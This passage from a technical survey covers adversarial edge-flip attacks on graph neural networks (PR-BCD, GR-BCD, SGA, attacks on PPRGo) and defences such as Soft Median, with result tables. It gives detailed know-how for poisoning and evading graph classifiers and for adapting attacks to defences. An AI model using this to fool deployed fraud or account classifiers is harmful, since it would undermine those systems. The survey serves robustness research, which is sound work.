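A GCN normally needs memory proportional to the number of edges, because it can skip pairs of nodes that have no edge between them. A gradient attack can compute a gradient for an absent edge only if the calculation includes that edge, so PGD has to store all n² entries of the adjacency matrix. PR-BCD stores only the real edges and the b candidates, so the memory it needs beyond what the model itself uses grows with b and doesn't depend on n.

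Geisler and colleagues count 20 bytes for each stored edge, with 8 for each of the two node numbers and 4 for the weight. A block of ten million pairs therefore takes 200 MB, or 400 MB if the software stores both directions, while the full matrix for ogbn-arxiv would take 115 GB. Real memory use is higher because the model also stores intermediate results for every candidate edge, and these grow with the block size b too. The block saves little memory on a small graph such as Cora ML, which has 2,810 nodes. Its full matrix takes 32 MB, and the block of one million pairs that Geisler and colleagues used for it takes 20 MB.

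The time per epoch also grows with b for PR-BCD, as b log b, where the logarithm comes from sorting. For PGD it grows as n².

The block size b must be larger than the budget Δ, and PyTorch Geometric enforces this. Each weight is at most 1, so a smaller block could never use the whole budget, and a block of exactly Δ pairs would leave nothing to choose between. However, each replacement keeps at most half of the block, so it can keep Δ whole flips only if b is at least 2Δ. Attackers usually set Δ as a share of the edges, so the smallest workable block grows in proportion to the number of edges.

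*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts PR-BCD to multigraphs, in which two accounts can have several transactions between them. The attacker rewires transactions, so each candidate pairs a transaction with a node. To form a block, the attack samples some of the transactions and, for each one, some of the nodes. Here too, the number of sampled transactions must be at least Δ.

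### Block size against epochs

A block covers a very small part of a large graph. The first three columns below are based on the graph and block sizes that Geisler and colleagues used. The last column gives an estimate of how many times the attack draws an average pair in 400 epochs, assuming it replaces between half and all of the block each time.

| Graph | Node pairs | Block | Share of pairs in one block | Draws per pair over the whole search |
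|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 3.9 million | 1 million | 25% | 50 to 100 |
| PubMed | 194 million | 2.5 million | 1.3% | 2.6 to 5.2 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 14.3 billion | 10 million | 0.07% | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| ogbn-products | 3 trillion | 10 million | 0.0003% | about 0.001 |

The attack samples every pair of nodes in Cora ML many times. It never samples most pairs in ogbn-arxiv, and in ogbn-products, a network of 2.4 million products, it samples about one pair in a thousand. At a fixed block size, the number of epochs needed to cover every pair grows with the square of the number of nodes, so the attack would lose its speed advantage if it covered them all.

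The attack can work without searching the whole graph because many flips are nearly as good as one another. In the eight-node graph, five of the seven direct flips bring node 0's margin to within 0.003 of the best value. On a large network, the attacker can link a target to thousands of nodes in other classes and needs only some of the good ones. Geisler and colleagues make a similar point, citing earlier random-search attacks that succeed without testing every edge.

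They tested the effect of block size with a budget of 10% of the edges, replacing node pairs for 50 epochs and fine-tuning for 250. On small graphs, a wide range of block sizes did about as well as PGD over all pairs, and sometimes better. On larger graphs the block size mattered more. When they varied the block size and the number of epochs but kept their product constant, they found that extra epochs could make up for a smaller block, so an attacker with too little memory for a large block can run the attack for longer instead.

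Two later tests partly agree. Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, ran the attack for 125 epochs on three citation networks. Very small blocks gave weaker attacks, and enlarging the block helped less once it covered a large part of the matrix. Akhondzadeh and colleagues increased the block from 500 pairs to four million, and separately increased the number of epochs, but neither change noticeably improved the attack. Their result fits a plateau at large block sizes, but not the weaker attacks that the other two groups found at small ones.

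The block an attacker gets is slightly smaller than the size they set. Drawing b different pairs is slow on a graphics processor, so the code draws with repetition and then removes duplicates. With one million draws on Cora ML, about 880,000 different pairs remain. Ten million draws on ogbn-arxiv lose about 3,500.

### GR-BCD, the greedy variant

Greedy randomized block coordinate descent (GR-BCD) uses the same kind of block but makes whole flips instead of building up fractional weights. In each epoch it draws a new block, computes the gradient for every node pair in it, and flips the pairs with the largest gradients. The next epoch continues from the altered graph.

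GR-BCD divides the budget evenly over the epochs. With about 800 flips and 500 epochs, PyTorch Geometric's version makes two flips in each of the first 300 or so epochs and one in each of the rest. If the budget is smaller than the number of epochs, it makes one flip per epoch until the budget runs out. On the eight-node graph, with all seven direct flips in the block and one flip per epoch, GR-BCD selects the same flips as FGA.

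GR-BCD has no step size to tune and no projection. Its block only has to hold the flips for one epoch, so b can be smaller than Δ, and its time per epoch grows linearly with b, without the logarithm. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that running any greedy attack with a large budget also produces an attack for every smaller budget.

GR-BCD's drawback is that it rarely reverses a flip. According to the example script in Debian, it is faster than PR-BCD at small budgets but less consistent.

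### Results on small graphs

Geisler and colleagues compared the two block attacks with the versions that search all node pairs. They chose the edge flips on an ordinary GCN, using masked cross-entropy for the greedy attacks and the tanh margin for the other two. The figures are the GCN's accuracy after the attack.

| Attack | Pairs searched | Cora ML, 5% budget | Cora ML, 10% budget | Citeseer, 10% budget |
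|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.716 |
| Greedy gradient | All | 0.713 | 0.641 | 0.574 |
| GR-BCD | Block | 0.697 | 0.622 | 0.550 |
| PGD | All | 0.726 | 0.662 | 0.594 |
| PR-BCD | Block | 0.713 | 0.645 | 0.568 |

Each block attack did between 1.3 and 2.6 points more damage than its counterpart. The researchers draw the safer conclusion that their attacks are as strong as the full versions, and they don't explain the small advantage. It may arise because changing the candidates at random keeps the attack from always following a misleading gradient to the same flips.

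The greedy attacks again do better on the GCN, but not on models that are harder to fool. In separate runs on Cora ML, Geisler and colleagues directly attacked the GCN and two other models. One, GDC, is a GCN that first spreads each node's links over longer distances with a PageRank calculation. The other, Soft Median GDC, is their own defence, which also gives less weight to neighbours whose features lie far from the median.

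| Attacked model | Clean accuracy | GR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 10% | GR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.827 | 0.619 | 0.635 | 0.475 | 0.478 |
| GDC | 0.842 | 0.703 | 0.645 | 0.623 | 0.532 |
| Soft Median GDC | 0.824 | 0.749 | 0.690 | 0.692 | 0.615 |

PR-BCD did six to nine points more damage than GR-BCD on the second and third models. Geisler and colleagues infer that a GCN is unusually easy for greedy attacks, since its gradient on the clean graph is a very good guide to which flips will work. On the other models the first flips are less reliable, and GR-BCD seldom undoes them. This is a good reason to test defences with PR-BCD, even though GR-BCD looks stronger on the standard benchmark.

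For a targeted attack, the attacker draws the block only from pairs that include the target. Geisler and colleagues compared this version with Nettack on GCNs. They used 40 targets for each of three random seeds and set each target's budget as a share of its degree. The table gives the misclassification rate.

| Budget (share of degree) | Cora ML, PR-BCD | Cora ML, Nettack | Citeseer, PR-BCD | Citeseer, Nettack |
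|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.292 | 0.208 | 0.125 | 0.133 |
| 25% | 0.375 | 0.367 | 0.417 | 0.425 |
| 50% | 0.642 | 0.533 | 0.658 | 0.667 |
| 100% | 0.958 | 0.917 | 0.850 | 0.858 |

On Cora ML, PR-BCD fooled between 1 and 13 more of the 120 targets than Nettack. On Citeseer, Nettack fooled one more target than PR-BCD at every budget. Geisler and colleagues call their attack slightly stronger, but by this measure it was stronger only on Cora ML. PR-BCD also had the advantage of access to the attacked GCN itself, while Nettack used its linear surrogate.

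### What can go wrong

Like the earlier attacks, PR-BCD is not guaranteed to find the best flips, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues have shown that it can fall well short of them. Their genetic search, EvA, lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. On Amazon Computers, a graph of products, accuracy fell to 77.3% under PR-BCD and 72.9% under EvA with a budget of 1%, and to 62.0% and 60.1% with a budget of 10%.

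In the targeted attacks, PR-BCD did better when the attacker could flip only one edge, and EvA did better with two or more flips. With up to ten flips per target on Cora ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA failed on 2. This fits the idea that gradients rank single flips fairly well but miss how flips combine. But EvA runs the model many more times and takes longer to reach its best result, so it is better suited to a researcher testing a model than to an attacker who can query the model only a few times.

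The relaxation gap is a second problem. PyTorch Geometric limits the harm by testing whole edge flips in every epoch, but it still computes the gradient on a graph with fractional edge weights.

PR-BCD also needs a model that accepts weighted edges and has a useful gradient for them. A GCN does, since it can sum fractional edges. The standard graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much attention to give each neighbour, does not take edge weights. The example script therefore adds the base-2 logarithm of the weight to the neighbour's attention score. A weight of 1 adds zero, which leaves the model unchanged, and a weight of 0 adds minus infinity, which removes the neighbour. A weight of 0.5 lowers the score by 1, which cuts the neighbour's share of attention to about 37% of its former size before the shares are rescaled to add up to 1.

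Some defences contain steps with no usable gradient, such as a filter that deletes suspicious edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues advise replacing such a step with a smooth approximation during the search, or leaving it out, and then testing the chosen edge flips on the complete defence. The attack has to be adapted to each new defence, and if it does little damage, the reason may be a poor approximation rather than a robust model.

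### Combining poisoning with evasion

PR-BCD as described so far is an evasion attack, since the model's weights stay fixed. For poisoning, the attacker retrains the model in every epoch. The example in Debian's *rbcd_attack_poisoning.py* resets the weights each time the attack needs a prediction, trains for 50 steps on the partly altered graph, and backpropagates through the training, as Metattack does.

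An attacker on a public network may be able to alter the graph both before and after training. Erdogan and colleagues called an attack that does both symbiotic and built one from PR-BCD. Their attacker changes edges under a single budget for both stages. The attacker knows the type of model but can only query the trained model, and so trains surrogates.

Two versions of the attack combine poisoning and evasion. The sequential attack uses half the budget on poisoning and the other half on evasion after the model has trained. Its poisoning stage doesn't account for the later evasion, though it can still help by lowering the margins of nodes it fails to flip. The joint attack simulates an evasion attack inside every poisoning step, and chooses the poisoning flips by how badly the retrained model does on the graph after both attacks.

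The table shows accuracy on the test nodes, which were 10% of each graph, with a total budget of 5% of the edges and 20 labelled nodes per class. The combined column gives the better result of the two versions, which makes the combined attack look slightly stronger.

| Model and graph | Clean | Evasion | Poisoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, CiteSeer | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| GCN, Cora | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
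| GCN, PubMed | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| GCN, Cora, test nodes join after training | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| GAT, Cora | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| APPNP, Cora | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

These drops are much larger than the ones Geisler and colleagues reported, and the small test sets explain much of the difference. On Cora, 5% of the edges is about 264 flips, and the test set has about 271 nodes, so the attacker has almost one flip for each test node. When Erdogan and colleagues attacked more test nodes with the same budget, evasion became much harder. Poisoning was less affected, particularly on PubMed.

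PubMed is the most striking case, with an accuracy of 3%. Random guessing among its three classes would be right about a third of the time, so the model has learned to give wrong answers consistently. Only 60 of PubMed's 19,717 nodes had labels, and Erdogan and colleagues suggest that poisoning does so much damage there because it interferes with how these few labels spread through the graph during training.

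The row in which test nodes join after training is closer to how a platform classifies new accounts. Poisoning alone did little there, but the combined attack reduced accuracy to 30%, compared with 42% when evasion used the whole budget. Training on a poisoned graph evidently made the model more vulnerable to evasion.

The combined attack beat poisoning alone for every model and graph tested, but evasion alone did more damage to GAT and APPNP (a network that spreads its predictions along the edges with PageRank) on Cora. A combined attacker could always put the entire budget into evasion, so the best possible combined attack can't be weaker than evasion alone. Splitting the budget evenly was probably a poor choice for these models.

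The joint attack did better than the sequential one in more cases, but often by less than one standard error. On Cora, the joint attack reduced the GCN's accuracy to 35% and the sequential attack reduced it to 37%. Against GAT on the same graph, the sequential attack did better, leaving 29% accuracy compared with 32% for the joint attack. Giving the simulated evasion attack more steps made no significant difference. Erdogan and colleagues think the poisoning stage may predict the later evasion flips poorly because there are so many possible flips.

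## Attack results on graphs of up to 111 million nodes

A direct attack has only n − 1 possible flips, so the candidates stay manageable even on a very large graph. Predicting the target's label after each flip is harder, because every new link brings another node's neighbours within range and a GCN has to gather features from all of them (message passing). Two methods avoid most of this work. The simplified gradient attack (SGA) uses only the part of the graph around the target, plus a few promising nodes from outside it. The other method runs PR-BCD against PPRGo, a model that replaces repeated message passing with a short list of relevant nodes.

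### SGA and the subgraph around the target

Li and colleagues introduced SGA in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*. Their surrogate is the linear model Â²XW, as in Nettack, so the attack can ignore everything more than two hops from the target. It runs as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the whole graph and keep W.
2. Find the rival class, which is the wrong class that the surrogate considers most likely for the target.
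3. Extract the subgraph of all nodes within two hops of the target and the edges between them.
4. Compute the gradient for a link between the target and each node of the rival class, and add the Δ nodes with the largest gradients to the subgraph.
5. Flip the pair with the largest gradient in the useful direction, as FGA does.
6. If the flip added an edge, bring in any nodes that are now within two hops.
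7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the budget runs out.

Step 4 cuts the list of possible additions to the size of the budget. With 40 classes, the average class on ogbn-arxiv has about 4,200 papers, and an attacker with ten flips keeps only ten of them. Ten are enough to fill the budget, but the attack chooses them before making any flips. On the eight-node graph with Δ = 2, SGA keeps nodes 6 and 7, whose links have the steepest slopes, and drops nodes 3, 4 and 5. It then adds 0–6 and 0–7, for a margin of 0.307. Nettack's pair, 0–3 and 0–6, gives a lower margin of 0.265, but SGA can't choose it after dropping node 3.

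Li and colleagues also divide the logits by 5 before the softmax, because they found that the surrogate was often so confident that its probabilities rounded to 1 and 0, which made the gradients vanish. In exact arithmetic the division shouldn't matter, because SGA, like Nettack, in effect maximises the difference between two logits, and dividing by 5 shrinks every gradient equally without changing their order. Any benefit must come from avoiding rounding errors.

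### SGA on Reddit

The largest network in the SGA experiments, taken from the discussion site Reddit, had 232,965 nodes and 11.7 million edges. Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test nodes, one at a time, and retrained the models on the altered graphs. The table shows the percentage of targets that the models still labelled correctly.

| Attack | GCN, PubMed | Linear model, Reddit | GCN, Reddit |
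|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 93.8 | 93.6 |
| Random | 78.2 | 88.6 | 89.4 |
| DICE | 67.1 | 84.2 | 88.2 |
| Nettack, direct | 3.4 | did not run | did not run |
| SGA, direct | 2.0 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| SGA, through neighbours | 70.7 | 78.9 | 83.6 |

SGA lost very little effectiveness by searching only a subgraph. On PubMed it slightly outperformed Nettack against all five models tested, and on Cora and Citeseer the two performed similarly. GraphSAGE was the most robust model, with 30.6% of its PubMed targets still classified correctly after SGA. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from those of its neighbours.

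The Reddit result depends on a large budget. Each target's budget equalled its degree, which averages about 100, so a typical attack could make about 100 flips. DICE had the same budget and lowered the GCN's accuracy by only about five points, so the choice of flips matters. But like the Nettack experiments, this one doesn't show how well a few flips would work on a well-connected node.

Using a subgraph also helps less when nodes have high degrees. With 100 links per node, a two-hop neighbourhood could hold about 10,000 nodes, or 4% of the Reddit graph. Geisler and colleagues point out that in a network with a few very popular nodes, the subgraph might cover much of the graph.

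### PPRGo and personalised PageRank

PPRGo comes from Bojchevski, Gasteiger and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Graph Neural Networks with Approximate PageRank*. It first runs an ordinary neural network on each node's own features, which gives a row of class scores H(j) for node j. It then combines the scores of the nodes that matter most to the target t:

Z(t) = softmax( Σ over the top k nodes j of π(t, j) H(j) )

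The weight π(t, j) is a personalised PageRank score. A random walker starts at t and, at each step, jumps back to t with probability α or otherwise moves to a random neighbour of the current node. The score π(t, j) is the long-run share of time the walker spends at j. Nearby nodes get most of the weight, but nodes more than two hops away can also receive some.

On a citation graph of 12.4 million papers, Bojchevski and colleagues found that the 32 nodes with the highest PageRank scores for a paper held, on average, the majority of that paper's total score. PPRGo can therefore predict a label from only the k highest-scoring nodes. Once the scores are available, prediction time is proportional to k and does not depend on the size of the graph. Training the model and labelling every paper in that graph took under two minutes on one machine. Bojchevski and colleagues also ran PPRGo on internal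 Google graphs with billions of nodes, which makes it a more realistic target for attacks than a two-layer GCN.

### Updating the scores after an edge flip

The attacker needs to know how a new link changes π, and recomputing PageRank for every candidate would be slow. It would also have to be done in a way that provides gradients. Geisler and colleagues solved both problems with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, meaning a change that equals one column multiplied by one row. PageRank fits because its scores come from a matrix inverse:

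Π = α (I − (1 − α) D⁻¹A)⁻¹

Row t of Π holds the target's scores π(t, j). D⁻¹A is the adjacency matrix with each row divided by the node's degree, so row t gives the probabilities of the walker's next move from t. If the attacker changes only the links from which the target draws information, only row t of D⁻¹A changes.

Let r(j) be the new probability of moving from t to j minus the old one. Then

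s = Σ over j of r(j) π(j)

π′(t) = π(t) + (1 − α) π(t, t) s / (α − (1 − α) s(t))

Here π(j) is node j's whole row of scores, s is a row of the same length, and s(t) is the entry of s for the target. Geisler and colleagues omit a factor of −(1 − α) from their formula for the row change. The update requires this factor, so the version here includes it.

In the eight-node graph, take α = 0.25 and let node 0 start drawing information from node 3. The walker at node 0 used to move to node 1 or node 2 with probability 1/2 each, and now moves to node 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each. So r is −1/6 for nodes 1 and 2 and +1/3 for node 3. The update needs only the scores for nodes 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the clean graph:

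| Nodes | Class | Node 0's scores before | Node 0's scores after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.455 | 0.357 |
| 1 and 2 | A | 0.545 | 0.286 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 0.162 |
| 4 and 5 | B | 0 | 0.195 |

If class-A nodes again score +1 and class-B nodes −1, node 0's margin falls from 1.0 to 0.286. Linking to node 6 instead would give the same margin, because the walker can return to class A only by jumping. The new neighbour's degree doesn't matter here, whereas in a GCN it affects the weight of the link.

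PR-BCD adds the flip weights of the candidate links to the target's old links and divides by the total to get the target's new row. The row changes smoothly with the weights, so the loss has a gradient with respect to each weight, and the attack needs no surrogate model.

Computing s takes O(bk) operations, because the block has b candidates and each brings a row of at most k non-zero scores. Geisler and colleagues used b = 2,500 on their largest graph. With k = 32, this would take about 80,000 multiplications, plus a few for the target's existing neighbours, regardless of the graph's size. The O(bk) complexity includes running the model, but the complexity of PR-BCD on a GCN does not.

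Cutting each row to k entries makes the update approximate, so Geisler and colleagues recalculated the target's scores on the final graph before counting a success. The difference between the approximate and recalculated scores was usually negligible.

### Targeted attacks on ogbn-products and Papers100M

Geisler and colleagues ran this attack on ogbn-products and on Papers100M, a citation network of 111 million papers. The search ran for 30 epochs, so on Papers100M it tried at most 75,000 possible neighbours for each target, less than 0.07% of the graph's nodes. The table gives misclassification rates for budgets set as a share of the target's degree.

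| Graph and model | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML, PPRGo | 13.3% | 31.7% | 42.5% | 58.3% |
| ogbn-products, GCN | 88.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| ogbn-products, PPRGo | 68.3% | 85.8% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Papers100M, PPRGo | 90.0% | 92.5% | 87.5% | 97.5% |

Papers100M has about 15 links per paper, so a budget of 25% allows three or four flips for an average paper. This budget was enough to change the predicted label of 37 out of 40 targets. Random flips did much less damage. On ogbn-products, with the same 25% budget, DICE made PPRGo misclassify 16.7% of targets.

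The Papers100M figures are rough because each comes from a single set of 40 targets, so one target changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. The targets also changed with the budget, because Geisler and colleagues included only nodes whose budget allowed at least one flip. At a 10% budget, a node needs at least ten links to qualify. Either the small sample or the change in targets could explain why the attack did worse at 50% than at 25%.

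### PR-BCD against SGA on ogbn-arxiv

Geisler and colleagues compared PR-BCD with SGA on ogbn-arxiv, attacking a GCN and the linear model that SGA uses as its surrogate. These are the misclassification rates for evasion, followed by the rates after retraining on the altered graph:

| Model and budget | PR-BCD | SGA |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, 25% of degree | 0.92, 0.82 | 0.58, 0.52 |
| GCN, 50% | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.90, 0.82 |
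| GCN, 100% | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Linear model, 25% | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.83, 0.83 |
| Linear model, 50% | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.94, 0.94 |

The 34-point gap on the GCN at the smallest budget arose mostly because PR-BCD used the GCN's own weights, while SGA chose its edge flips on the linear model and transferred them. When both attacks targeted the linear model, the gap shrank to eight points. Geisler and colleagues attribute PR-BCD's remaining advantage to SGA's restriction to a subgraph, but it could also come from differences in how the two attacks search.

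So the comparison reflects the attacks' access to the victim more than the quality of their search. PR-BCD may still search somewhat better. In the later benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, where both attacks used surrogates, PR-BCD fooled a GCN on more targets than SGA did on Cora and Citeseer with a single flip.

Retraining made no difference on the linear model but weakened PR-BCD by ten points on the GCN. A likely reason is that the linear model has essentially one best set of weights, and a few flips in a graph of 169,343 nodes hardly change it. A GCN retrained from new random weights reaches a different solution, so some flips chosen for the old weights stop working.

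### The Soft Median defence

A GCN adds up its neighbours' vectors, so one neighbour with extreme values can pull the total a long way. In place of the sum, Geisler and colleagues use the Soft Median. It takes the median of the neighbours' vectors in each dimension, measures the distance c(v) from each neighbour's vector x(v) to that median, and computes

Σ over v of w(v) x(v), with w = softmax( −c / (T √h) )

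Here h is the length of the vectors and T is the temperature. At a very low temperature, only the neighbour closest to the median counts. At a very high temperature, the result is the ordinary average. When links have different weights, as in PPRGo, the method takes a weighted median and multiplies each w(v) by the link's weight.

Suppose a node combines four numbers, three of them +1 from its own class and one −1 from an attacker's link. The plain average is 0.5. The median is +1, so the attacker's number is at a distance of 2 and the others are at 0. With T = 0.5, the attacker's number gets a weight of e⁻⁴, or 0.018, and the others each get 1, so the weighted average is 0.99. If the attacker adds two more links with −1, there are three of each number, so the median is 0 and the protection is lost.

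Geisler and colleagues proved that an attacker must control about half of the inputs to move the Soft Median arbitrarily far, which is the best any such method can do. The proof doesn't guarantee correct labels, since a much smaller shift can be enough to change one. In practice, the defence made a large difference on the big graphs:

| Graph, PPRGo with Soft Median | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
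| Cora ML | 12.5% | 20.8% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| ogbn-products | 10.8% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| Papers100M | 25.0% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 30.0% |

On Papers100M with a 25% budget, the defence reduced the misclassification rate from 92.5% to 32.5%. In the main text, Geisler and colleagues say that it cut the attacker's success on ogbn-products from 90% to 1% at a budget of 50%, but their detailed results give 14.2% for PR-BCD. The closest figure to 1% is 0.8%, for the random DICE attack, so the claim may mix the two attacks. Even at 14.2%, the defence stopped most of the attacks.

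The Soft Median slightly lowers accuracy on clean graphs, from 75.7% to 74.9% for PPRGo on ogbn-products. Lowering its temperature reduces clean accuracy a little more but makes the model more robust, up to a point. When Geisler and colleagues set the temperature too low on Papers100M, both clean accuracy and robustness fell.

### Global attacks on the larger graphs

The largest graph used for global attacks was ogbn-products. Geisler and colleagues chose the edge flips on a three-layer GCN and applied the same flips to the other models, so the attack on every model except the GCN was a transfer attack. The table shows accuracy before and after PR-BCD with a budget of 10% of the edges.

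| Model | ogbn-arxiv, clean | ogbn-arxiv, attacked | ogbn-products, clean | ogbn-products, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.706 | 0.235 | 0.751 | 0.465 |
| PPRGo | 0.699 | 0.507 | 0.757 | 0.672 |
| PPRGo with Soft Median | 0.684 | 0.567 | 0.749 | 0.695 |

On ogbn-products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed the GCN's accuracy below 60%. A neural network that ignores edges and uses only each product's own features reaches about the same accuracy, so past that point using the graph makes predictions worse. The graph has about 62 million edges, so an attacker would have to flip 1.2 million, or roughly one for every two products.

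The same percentage budget can also allow very different numbers of flips per tested node. On ogbn-arxiv, a budget of 10% of all edges allowed about 116,000 flips, or more than two for each of the roughly 49,000 tested papers. On Cora ML, 10% allowed about 800 flips for some 2,500 tested nodes, or about one for every three. The attacker on ogbn-arxiv therefore had about seven times as many flips per tested node. Part of this difference is fair, since papers on ogbn-arxiv have more links.

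Akhondzadeh and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the budget as a share of the edges that touch the attacked nodes, so links between two nodes outside the test set don't enlarge it. They also found that a large global attack works better when it splits the attacked nodes into groups, attacks one group at a time with a proportional part of the budget, and starts each attack from the graph the previous one left. This improved their genetic search on ogbn-arxiv by at least 8% and also strengthened PR-BCD with the same block size. The PR-BCD results on ogbn-arxiv may therefore understate what a better-organised attack could do.

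The figures for PPRGo and the Soft Median are even less certain, because the flips were not optimised against those models. On Cora ML, Geisler and colleagues also attacked a version of the Soft Median defence directly. With a 10% budget, this lowered its accuracy by 13.4 points, while flips transferred from a GCN lowered it by only 7.2. They could not repeat the direct attack on large graphs because it needs the inverse of an n by n matrix.

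Other defences have the same gap in their evidence. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a defence that cleans up a graph's edges before a model uses the graph. The defence can process ogbn-arxiv in batches, but a gradient attack can't split its calculation in the same way, so the evaluation on that graph used only transfer attacks. The researchers suggest that this could be an advantage. That may be true against an attacker who relies on gradients, but it also means the defence hasn't faced the strongest standard test on that graph.

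### Why large graphs looked more fragile

Geisler and colleagues concluded that large graphs are more fragile than small ones. With a 10% budget, the global attack reduced the GCN's accuracy by 22% of its clean value on Cora ML, 67% on ogbn-arxiv and 38% on ogbn-products. These figures are weak evidence that size increases fragility. ogbn-products has 14 times as many nodes as ogbn-arxiv, but the GCN lost much less accuracy on it. The attack also had a larger budget per tested node on ogbn-arxiv, which inflates that figure.

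The targeted attacks are stronger evidence because each target has its own budget. With a budget of 25% of the target's degree, PR-BCD fooled the GCN on 37.5% of targets in Cora ML, 92% in ogbn-arxiv and 95% in ogbn-products.

Rounding partly explains why attacks succeed less often on small graphs. An attacker can't make a fraction of a flip, so with a 25% budget, a node with seven links gets one flip, or 14% of its links, while a node with 50 links gets 12 flips, or 24%. Small graphs have a larger share of low-degree nodes, so rounding reduces their attackers' budgets more. But with a 100% budget, which needs no rounding, attacks on PPRGo still succeeded on 95.0% of target nodes in ogbn-products and only 58.3% in Cora ML.

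A second possible cause is the number of nodes in the graph. An attacker on ogbn-products can pick new neighbours from 2.4 million products, compared with 2,810 papers on Cora ML, and is more likely to find a few with extreme features that strongly affect the prediction. The Soft Median results fit this explanation. The defence is designed to give extreme neighbours less weight, and at a 50% budget it cut the misclassification rate by about 20% on Cora ML and by 85% on ogbn-products.

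The datasets also differ in their classes and features. Cora ML has seven classes and ogbn-arxiv has 40, so an attacker on ogbn-arxiv has more wrong labels to aim for. Geisler and colleagues mention that ogbn-arxiv has continuous features, and they leave a rigorous study of graph size to later work. Such a study could attack samples of different sizes from one network, which would keep the classes and the type of features the same.

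## Doubts about the evidence, 2022 and 2023

Two objections affect most of the results so far. Mujkanovic and colleagues argued that published defences look more robust than they are, because researchers had tested them with flips chosen against an undefended model. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) argued that the success of some attacks is overstated, because an attacker with enough flips can change which label is correct.

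### Defences that faced only transferred attacks

Researchers typically tested a defence with a transfer attack, built by running Nettack or Metattack on a linear GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and found that virtually none had been tested with an attack designed for that specific defence.

Many defences had also been based on the behaviour of a single attack. Nettack, for example, tends to link nodes with dissimilar features, so one defence deletes links between dissimilar nodes. That works against Nettack as published, but an attacker who expects this defence can link nodes that are just similar enough to avoid deletion.

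Mujkanovic and colleagues picked seven defences to attack, mostly the most cited one in each category, and fixed the list before running any experiments. The table describes each defence and the main change they made to their attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Change to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes links between nodes with few features in common | Nettack skips flips that the filter would undo |
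| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its strongest patterns | Weight each flip by how much of it survives the simplification |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph during training | Attack several models with different starting weights, one picked at random in each step |
| RGCN | Describes each node by a probability distribution and gives uncertain values less weight | Almost none |
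| GNNGuard | Deletes links between dissimilar nodes in every layer | Let the gradient pass through the filter during the search |
| GRAND | Trains on many randomly altered copies of the data | For poisoning, use one copy per step and the same random numbers throughout |
| Soft Median GDC | Gives less weight to neighbours far from the median | Drop the hard filter, and measure distances to all nodes, not just neighbours |

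Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to break. Gradient attacks worked on it without modification, because an edge flip that its filter would undo has a gradient of zero.

Fitting an attack to SVD-GCN took three days. The gradient through its simplification step is unstable, so the researchers replaced the step with a formula. They simplified the clean matrix once, scored each node by how much of a change there would survive the simplification, and weighted each edge flip by the average score of its two nodes. Nettack could use the same weights by adding their logarithm to its score. The fitted attacks mostly connected nodes with very many links, because those nodes produce the strongest patterns in the matrix.

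For attacks on one node, Mujkanovic and colleagues also wrote a greedy brute-force search. It runs the attacked model once for every possible flip at the target or its neighbours, makes the most damaging flip, and repeats. The search follows Nettack's loop without the surrogate, so it adapts to any model automatically, but the number of model runs grows in proportion to the product of the budget, the number of nodes and the target's degree.

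### How far robustness fell

The experiments used Cora ML and Citeseer, with budgets of up to 15% of the edges for global attacks and up to twice the target's degree for targeted ones. Many defences did poorly with their published settings, so the researchers first tuned the settings for robustness. They also tuned the plain GCN used as the baseline.

They plotted accuracy against budget, using the strongest attack at each budget, and measured the area under the curve. For global attacks, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, since a defender below that level would do better to discard the graph. The fitted attacks reduced this area by 40% on average compared with transferred attacks.

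Almost half of the defences did worse than the plain GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as it was. SVD-GCN did worst, with accuracy below 24% on Cora ML at a budget of 2%. GRAND and the Soft Median kept some of their advantage in some settings. Geisler and colleagues had already attacked the Soft Median directly, which was unusual at the time, but the new attacks lowered its measured robustness further.

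PGD was nearly always the strongest global evasion attack. For single targets, brute force was usually strongest, with PGD close behind. Several defences withstood the original Nettack but not versions adapted to them. Giving Nettack the defended model's own weights rarely helped, so it had mostly lacked knowledge of the filter. In the global tests, the fast gradient attack was weak against every defence except SVD-GCN, but the version tested chose all its flips from a single gradient, whereas FGA usually recalculates the gradient after each flip.

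### The test on ogbn-arxiv

Most of the seven defences cannot run on large graphs, so Mujkanovic and colleagues built a simple one, Cosine-GCN, for ogbn-arxiv. It deletes links between papers whose features have low cosine similarity. They attacked it with PR-BCD, using a block of one million pairs, 200 epochs of replacing pairs and 50 epochs of fine-tuning.

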